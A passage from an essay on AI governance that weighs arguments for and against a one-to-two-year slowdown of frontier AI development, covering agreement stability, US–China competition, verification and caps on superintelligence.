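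Stocker adds that suspicion alone can cause an agreement to collapse, because each party expects to gain less from holding back if it thinks others are more likely to cheat. If five powers each have an independent 1% chance a year of breaking the agreement, it has a 90% chance of lasting two years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, each power's annual chance of cheating would have to be about 1 in 475,000.

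### A slowdown of a year or two

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a much shorter delay. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to provide much evidence. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

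Amodei wants time to test AI systems and learn how they work, and nobody expects to settle ethics in two years, so MacAskill's argument from moral error carries over only weakly. The option-value argument carries over better, because developers would be waiting for facts that could change what they do next. The delay still has a downside. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei acknowledged that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits".

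Two of Hanson's objections matter for a two-year slowdown only if governments keep extending it. People are unlikely to come to see such a short slowdown as the ideal way to live, and a fixed end date leaves nobody with a veto. Larks's objection hardly applies, since the rest of the economy could keep growing.

Hanson's worry about central power applies even to a short delay. When Amodei called for a law to control the pace of AI, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Stocker's problem also remains, because a body set up to enforce two years of restraint could last longer than that.

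Competition is the hardest problem for a short delay. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Anthropic has also warned that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind". A country that stopped alone for two years could therefore lose its lead.

Others think the United States has room to slow down. Writing for Forethought in 2026, Avi Parrack argues that the country's real advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to draw on. LawAI argues that if the two countries are close to parity, each has to take seriously the chance of losing and should be less willing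 to race. That argument is weaker for a country that thinks it would also lose by stopping.

The United States and China would each need to know that the other had slowed its AI development. Anthropic promised outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI agreed to give them similar access. They might notice a secret training run at a company that had let them in, but they couldn't check a Chinese laboratory that had not given them access. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments use their AI talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

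They would also have to agree on what to limit. IFP, a policy institute, supports preparing the option but objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit might last far longer than two years, which would again raise the question of who could lift it.

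Building new models more slowly wouldn't stop existing ones from influencing people. Wiblin notes that hundreds of millions of people already ask AI about politics, their mental health and how to treat others. Ruth's assistant would also keep drafting her messages. But researchers could use the two years to record how people answer questions about their values, and how readily they change their minds, before more capable assistants arrive.
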